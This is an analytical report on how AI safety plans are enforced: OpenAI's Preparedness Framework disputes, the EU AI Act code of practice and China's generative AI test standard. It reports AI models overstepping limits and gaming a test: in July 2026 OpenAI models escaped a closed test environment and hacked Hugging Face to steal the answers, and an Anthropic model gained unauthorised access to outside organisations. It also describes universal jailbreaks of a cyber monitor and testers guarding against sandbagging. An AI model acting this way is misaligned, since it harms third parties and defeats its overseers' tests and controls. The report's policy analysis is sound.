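An allegation against OpenAI in February 2026 was an early test of whether anyone could hold a company to a plan it had written itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI watches for dangerous abilities in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines a High and a Critical level for each. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

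Each covered model goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then considers the scores alongside other evidence and may ask for extra checks, including red-teaming by human experts.

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the preset scores on all three cybersecurity tests. OpenAI couldn't be certain that the model's abilities were at the High level, but as a precaution treated it as its first High model for cybersecurity.

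For a High cybersecurity model, OpenAI's framework describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". The concern is that a model skilled at hacking and used throughout the company could disable the controls on it. The risk column describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

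The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. Its tests and internal experts had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

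The two sides hardly disagreed about what OpenAI had done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company reviewed its staff's use of the model only afterward, and that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. OpenAI didn't have the safeguards that the framework may have required.

The wording favours the Midas Project. The phrase about autonomy helps explain why OpenAI wanted the safeguard, but the requirement itself doesn't make autonomy a condition. The framework separately lists a model's "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model is safe. OpenAI could therefore have made its argument within the framework, in a safeguards report supported by evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review from April 2025, long before the dispute, observed that cybersecurity was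 the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

In OpenAI's defense, a safeguard against a danger that depends on autonomy is arguably pointless for a model without autonomy, and OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the system card on the day of the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release.

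OpenAI's interpretation also makes the promise harder to check. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. If the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can measure well, the decision rests on the judgement of the company's own experts.

It is unclear whether SB 53 applied to this document. The law penalises a company for departing from the framework it publishes to comply with the law, and OpenAI did not publish a document that it identified as its SB 53 framework until May 2026. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

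The allegation was still much stronger than the 2024 complaints about GPT-4o, because The Midas Project could cite a sentence OpenAI itself had written. The earlier critics thought a week of testing was too short but had no such text to cite.

### Six jailbreaks and no pass mark

The same system card is unusually informative about red-teaming, which the dispute did not involve. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the automated monitor meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. For 1,375 of those hours, they looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on all six test requests, and found six such methods. They spent the other 2,151 hours looking for harmful material that the monitor had missed, and found 132 examples.

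OpenAI said it would fix the jailbreaks but decided they were no reason to delay the launch, since the monitor was only one of several safeguards. Nothing in its framework suggests it should have delayed, because OpenAI had never said how many jailbreaks would be too many. The testers had worked with earlier models connected to the monitor, not with GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. The jailbreak got at least one forbidden answer within 200 tries on 77.8% of the test requests. OpenAI noticed that its more skilled teams found jailbreaks faster, while less skilled teams spent longer and found none. A plan promising 3,000 hours of red-teaming would be easy to check, but the figure would mean little without some indication of who the testers were.

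### "Halt further development"

A harder test of the framework came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment during an internal cybersecurity test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking such targets given only a general goal.

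*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts said the models seemed to have crossed this threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought they had, on a plain reading, but conceded that the wording left room for argument. The flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level.

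OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. On 7 August, it had determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. Many tasks involving Astra had stopped, but some training continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

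It is hard to say whether this was the halt that OpenAI had promised. The company could resume development once it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and it set that standard itself. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, yet in August 2026 it was still planning the update. However, OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research. The Hugging Face incident would probably have forced some of those changes anyway, but a company that regarded its plan as mere publicity would have had little reason to announce that its model was in the most dangerous category.

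### What deception law can reach

Companies also make safety claims outside any legally required plan, and US consumer-protection law can apply to these. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is praise so exaggerated or vague that ordinary people don't take it seriously.

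"We build the most trustworthy AI in the world" is puffery. "Outside experts attacked this model for 200 hours before release" is a statement of fact, which the FTC could check by asking for the contracts and time sheets. "We test our models rigorously" is in between. It would presumably be deceptive if the company had done no testing, but much harder to challenge if it had done a little.

Materiality, meaning whether a statement affected a customer's choice, is a further obstacle. A customer who pays for a chatbot to help with homework may well care whether it is safe for children. It would be harder to show that the same customer chose it because experts had tested whether it would help with nerve agents. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk avoids this problem because the state doesn't have to show materiality.

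The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. According to CBS News, the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can use subpoenas to obtain internal test records, which Wang and colleagues did not have when they scored the White House commitments. An investigation is not a finding that anyone deceived the public.

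On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that OpenAI had used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded warnings about potential harms, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls and begins with the words "Not so." Parents might rely on the claims on such a page, so it is a more promising target for a lawsuit than a technical plan that few customers have read.

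### Will companies write weaker plans?

All of these laws have the awkward effect of encouraging vague promises. A company that makes a precise promise can be caught breaking it, while one that writes "we may consult experts where appropriate" is almost impossible to catch, so a sensible lawyer would recommend the second wording. Johnston said SB 53 demands little more than that a company adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

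A company can also change its plan. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

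Some evidence suggests that legal duties lead to more cautious wording. In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal obligations. This is now OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and a public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

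| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Top level for cybersecurity | Exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or new attack strategies, without human guidance | The same, in almost identical words |
| What follows at that level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No specific rule; OpenAI won't deploy a model unless it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
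| Misalignment safeguards one level below | Required for large-scale internal use | No specific requirement |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI "will" work with them if it decides a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek their input |

The binding document therefore lacks the two promises that critics had tried to hold OpenAI to in February and July. OpenAI might have left them out for a more innocent reason than fear of liability, such as wanting one document that satisfied several jurisdictions. The new framework is also broader in places, with tiers for loss of control and a tentative section on manipulation. OpenAI may well continue to do more than it has legally promised. It has let outside groups evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the word "may" allows it to continue, but that wording would make it hard for California to penalise the company if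 it stopped.

The older Preparedness Framework still has some legal force, because SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could be liable if it told the public that it follows the framework but secretly didn't. It would, however, have a good-faith defence, which isn't available if it departs from the binding plan.

Supporters of these laws reply that legislators would do worse if they wrote the tests themselves. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. Companies have much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own methods, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. This is a good argument against putting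 a fixed list of attacks into a statute. It is less persuasive as a defence of "may", since a state could require outside testing of every covered model, and publication of the hours and access the testers had, without choosing a single test. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as a decision that California still has to make.

Competition may also push some companies to ask for stricter rules. A developer that adopts expensive safeguards is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, so it may try to persuade the state to require them of everyone. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to require monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren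 Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who thought the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

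## The European Union's testing duty and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to attack their own models, which neither Biden's executive order nor California's SB 53 does. The duty is a single sentence, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised methods reflecting "the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks.

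A company would break this duty if it never attacked its model, or if it did but kept no record. The duty doesn't specify who should do the testing, how long it should last or what result should stop a release. *Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, adds that testing should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market, and may be internal or external "as appropriate". Most of the remaining detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025.

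### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models and could have a significant, widespread impact in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order and SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

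A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it learns that the model will. In the notification it can argue that the model isn't among the most capable. If the Commission rejects the argument, the company's duties still date from when the model met the threshold. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

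### What the Code adds about the tests

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter on safety and security (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The chapter has ten commitments, each divided into measures. Much of what matters for testing is in the appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

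Companies that sign must assess at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples such as discrimination and threats to privacy. Bias was one of the five areas in the White House commitments, but the code treats it only as a possible addition. Manipulation is now on the compulsory list.

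Red-teaming appears in the main text only as one example of how to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks and simulations. But evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a company can't rely on fixed questions alone. It must also test whether its safeguards hold under attack, for instance against jailbreaks or retraining. The more its case for safety relies on those safeguards, the more thoroughly it should test them. A company that considers its model too weak to help anyone build a weapon can therefore test its safeguards less thoroughly than one that admits the model could help and relies on a filter to stop it.

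The appendix on elicitation, testers' efforts to draw out everything a model can do, is stricter than anything in the American texts. A model that fails a hacking task when simply prompted may succeed with better tools, more time to reason and some extra training. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. If one scenario involves criminals who retrain the model, testers must do more than type prompts. They must also minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming.

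The appendices also suggest qualifications for testers, including a PhD or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, authorship of a published evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. Testers should get adequate access, including, "as appropriate", the model's internal signals, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power and engineering support to rerun tests and fix faults that make the model look less capable than it is.

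Testers also need time. Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, the code of practice gives a number, offering at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is four working weeks, compared with the one week OpenAI's safety team had for GPT-4o. Because the figure is an example, a company that allowed ten days wouldn't automatically break its promise. But it would have to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, what resources its testers had, and could expect to be asked why ten days were enough.

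The code sets no pass mark, so each company defines its own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company then applies a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. This is much like the Seoul promise, except that the company also has to justify its tiers to a regulator.

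The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that its drafters deliberately left out key performance indicators (figures for judging whether a company has met a measure) and sharpened the reporting duties instead. It tells readers not to expect such indicators in the final version either.

### When outside evaluators are required

Signatories must have independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate a model. The definition of "independent external" rules out anyone who depends on the company financially, operationally or through its management. Microsoft's testers, who are "independent of the product teams", wouldn't qualify. The definition doesn't settle whether a fee creates financial dependence. An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from one developer presumably isn't dependent on it, and one that gets 80% presumably is, but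 the Code sets no threshold.

A company can do without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when it cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is reasonable, since few people can test whether a model helps with nerve agents. But evaluators may turn down a job because the company offers poor pay or restrictive terms, and the company could then report that it had found nobody.

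The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed, for example, might learn very little from repeating the whole assessment.

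The earlier model can be one that never went through the process itself, provided that it was on the market before the Code's publication, and that the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could therefore be exempt from outside testing because it resembles an old one that no outsider had tested.

### One model from notification to report

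Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March 2027 that a planned model will cross the threshold, and wants to release it on 1 June. The timetable below ignores public holidays and assumes the signatory uses all the time the Act and the Code allow, and spends 20 business days each on the search and the testing.

| Step | Date | Document that shows compliance | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | By 15 March | The notification, with any argument that the model poses no systemic risk | The Commission |
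| Look for outside evaluators | From 6 April | The public call, if the company issues one | Anyone |
| Confirm the safety framework | By 12 April | The framework, including the company's risk tiers | The AI Office, unredacted, by 19 April |
| Test the model | 4 to 31 May | Detailed records of the evaluations, which the company keeps for ten years | The AI Office, if it asks |
| Decide whether to release | By 1 June | The company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, in its Model Report | The AI Office |
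| Release the model | 1 June | The complete Model Report | The AI Office, normally by 1 June |
| Inform the public | No fixed date | Summaries of the framework and the report | Anyone, if the company has to publish them |

The Model Report is the main evidence. Samwald and colleagues specify that it must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and what access and resources internal and external testers received. It must also include any available reports by the outside evaluators. If there were none, the company must show which exception applied. Wang and colleagues couldn't find these details when they scored the White House commitments.

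The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Because the samples are random, the company can't choose the answers that make the model look safest. An official who reads them can see whether the questions were hard and whether the scorers passed replies they should have failed.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release, and may not have all of it by then. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, in this example until 22 June. Meanwhile, the company must send an interim version that explains why it accepts the risks and describes any wider changes in the risk landscape. The interim version doesn't have to include the full test results, so the public could use the model for three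 weeks before the AI Office saw them.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so it has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories.

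xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said in July 2025 that it supported the safety provisions but that other parts would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules overreach. Meta isn't on the list at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that month that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Kaplan had a point about external testing. Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators, and the preamble treats internal and external testing as alternatives, whereas the Code normally requires both. But signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that objects to this requirement can try to comply with Article 55 in another way.

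Article 55 binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It might submit its own testing protocol, with evidence that its internal testers are skilled and independent enough to make outside testers unnecessary. The Commission would then decide whether that was adequate. Signing is supposed to be less work and to give a company more legal certainty, although under the Code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Once there is a formal European standard, meeting it would put companies in a stronger position, because it creates a legal presumption that they comply.

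The Code may in practice become the standard for all providers, including those that haven't signed it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, concludes that the office expects companies either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he benefits if they take compliance seriously, but he has also dealt with the office directly. Outsiders also use the Code as a standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's appendices with the practice of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not on the Commission's list.

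### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, whereas SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

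The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, with additional questions on article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked how companies protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. She didn't name the recipients, but said some providers hadn't needed a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

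On 1 September, reports such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) brought news of requests to dozens of companies to a wider public. These reports seem to describe the August round, not a new one. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this statement new in connection with specific incidents.

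Two of the recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments.

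*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's wording gives each side some support. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before they go on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased. But the other had been released, and article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

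It is also doubtful that the AI Office has enough people to check what it receives. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit, with pay high enough to compete for leading technical experts. In November, several civil-society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like test results, and to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

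### Objections and the drafters' replies

One complaint is the burden on companies, few of which could easily assemble specialists on four kinds of catastrophe, give them a month with an unprotected model and write everything up for a regulator. The drafters answer, in the statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, that they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it or give companies a quick way to contest it. The chapter also lets smaller companies report in less detail and doesn't require anyone to repeat an assessment that is still valid.

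Others object that the important words are vague. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes "beyond best practice", and it defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best. Unlike a list of approved attacks, this standard can rise without an amendment to the Code. If researchers publish a better jailbreak in spring, testers should be using something at least as good by autumn. But a company and the AI Office may well disagree about which methods are at the forefront. The company has to keep a justification for its choice, which gives them a basis for discussion but no rule for settling the disagreement.

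Charnock and colleagues make the narrower criticism that the Code calls for appropriate access for outside evaluators without specifying what this means in practice. A company could offer an ordinary chat window, call it appropriate for the risk in question, and leave the AI Office to show otherwise.

The drafters' general reply is that AI changes quickly, so people should interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. They also recommended reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, and asked the AI Office to supply guidance in the meantime. The European Commission has since published some. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret the commitment about who inside a company is responsible for risk, and includes a detailed checklist. A similar report could settle what access a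 biologist or a hacker needs. The drafters specified a number for testing time, so rapid change doesn't fully explain why they left access undefined.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Summaries of Model Reports need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. California requires a published report with every new frontier model. The drafters say the removals protect security and trade secrets, and the Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. None of this explains why a company should get to decide that no summary is necessary.

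The public may learn more from outside evaluators. After a release, signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and public safety. They also can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after being told of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

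## China's generative AI standard with fixed question counts and pass rates

China's rules for chatbots contain many figures for judging whether a company has met a requirement. A company should test its chatbot on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 listed risks. The EU's code omits such figures by design, and none of the American or European texts is nearly as precise about what counts as a pass.

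### Which services the rules cover

The figures come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003 from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are all affected by the standard, helped draft it.

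The standard applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and primarily to those with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". It sets no computing threshold and does not compare models with the frontier, so it can cover a small company's mediocre chatbot. It does not cover a very powerful model that a developer uses only internally. The definition of a provider mentions chat and programming interfaces, followed by "etc.", so it is unclear whether a company that only publishes its model's weights is a provider.

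The tests matter because they are part of filing, the procedure for registering a service with the authorities. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023, require a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260-003 provides the standard for that assessment. The company carries out the assessment and submits the report when it files.

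Under TC260-003, the company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does its own, the report must be signed by its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment. The legal representative may also fill one of the other two roles. The report must give a verdict on each requirement ("conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable") and supporting evidence.

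The regulator therefore receives the results in a form it can check, but the public doesn't. The 2025 standard calls for providers to publish their service's limitations and a summary of the models behind it, but not the test scores.

TC260-003 is less clear about the consequences of failure. A company that misses a requirement can explain what it has done and how it plans to comply later. It then concludes overall that it "partially" meets the requirements. Neither document specifies whether the regulator must reject such a filing.

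### The numbers

The current tests of a model's answers are as follows.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, with people marking | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Safe answers, with software marking | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
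| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last test keeps a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question, which would produce almost no harmful content but would be useless. The questions the chatbot should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic either.

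The standard is recommended, not mandatory, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. The 90% pass rate appears in the main text as something providers "shall" ensure, but the question counts, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET's translators add that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models. Still, a company that needs the regulator to accept its filing has a good reason to use the regulator's preferred method.

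### What a 90% pass rate can detect

A random sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to separate models whose average rate of safe answers is slightly above the required 90% from those slightly below it. A model that would answer 88% of similar questions safely over the long run would give 880 safe answers per sample on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The 900 needed to pass is almost two standard deviations higher, so the model would pass about 3% of the time. A model with a true rate of 92% would fail about 1% of the time.

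A high average can still hide a serious weakness. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. If only 50 of the 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism, a model could fail all 50, answer everything else safely and score 97.5%. The refusal test might also miss this weakness, because its bank of 500 needs only 20 questions on each risk. A model that answered all 20 on promoting terrorism but refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96%.

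The company also writes the questions. The standard specifies their number and subjects, but not their difficulty. Two companies could both report 93% even if one used blunt requests that any modern chatbot would refuse and the other used the best jailbreaks it could find.

A high score is also weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps trying. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. If the model fails on 10% of attempts, the most the standard allows, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts.

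A stricter pass mark wouldn't solve this without a much larger sample. A model that fails on 0.3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a failure, yet someone who tried 100 times would have about a 26% chance of making it fail at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. Attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their chances. On the other hand, a 1% failure rate might come from a few questions that the model always fails, in which case repeating any of the others would never work.

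How much this matters depends on the harm. A chatbot's owner can probably tolerate it insulting people from a particular region once in 100 conversations while they fix the model. But if the chatbot gives working instructions for a nerve agent once in 100 attempts, a single attacker can get them by trying repeatedly.

### How much of this is red-teaming?

Sampling questions from a fixed bank is an evaluation rather than red-teaming, because the tester asks a question, marks the answer and moves on. The procedure doesn't require testers to keep trying after a refusal, as a red-teamer would by rephrasing the request, pretending to be a doctor or splitting the question into harmless-looking parts.

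Some of the work around the test is more adversarial than the test itself. The appendix recommends updating the question banks at least once a month, and a company could use its red team to find new questions. The 2025 standard also suggests that companies improve their models during training with a "safety risk test question bank", defined as a collection of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". Finding those questions requires someone to attack the model. But a company could still pass if it bought a list of questions and never attacked its own model.

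### Which harms are on the list

Eight of the 17 risks that need the most questions are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image and promoting terrorism or obscenity. The other nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, region or occupation. The remaining 14 risks include copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets, defamation and invasion of privacy. Two of these 14, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply mainly to services such as medical information and psychological counselling.

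The Chinese list names only one of the five areas in the White House commitments, discrimination. It doesn't mention the other four, which are biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and the effects of connecting a model to tools. A nerve agent recipe would presumably count as a bad answer, because the list includes endangering national security and "other content prohibited by laws". But a company could pass without asking its model any questions about weapons. The test also measures what a chatbot is willing to say, so it wouldn't show how capable the model is once somebody removes its safeguards.

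The 2024 document did mention some of these dangers. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test to this passage, which was in chapter 4, and the compulsory assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. A company could ignore the passage and still report that it fully met the requirements. The passage is not in the 2025 standard.

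### How companies prepare

China's tests have created a market for the specialised agencies described in Woo's Wall Street Journal report, *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*. According to telecomlive.in's summary, *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, these agencies work like test-preparation services and help AI companies train their chatbots to satisfy the censorship rules.

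Under the standard, each company builds its own bank of at least 2,000 questions and samples from it, although both accounts make it sound as if every chatbot is given the same 2,000. The 95% refusal rate applies to a separate test. Officials can also use the standard as a reference, so they may well test chatbots with their own questions. That would help explain why a company would pay for coaching when it could otherwise write easy questions for itself.

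The standard itself suggests training a model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, so preparing for the test is legitimate. Training is also how companies get chatbots to give the acceptable answers the authorities want. But neither document requires the company to keep the final test questions out of the training data. If the same questions appear in both, a score of 95% may show only that the model has learned those answers, and a user who words a question differently could get a different result.

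### Moves toward testing for severe risks

In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. The centre, which had helped draft the 2025 standard, said that current frameworks don't meet complex safety needs, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will test resistance to jailbreaks and add stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many varied inputs to see what breaks it.

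This would make the testing more like red-teaming, but it would not necessarily cover the most severe risks. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the existing standard, so the list may not have changed much. Its six dimensions include content safety, fairness and privacy, but none is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

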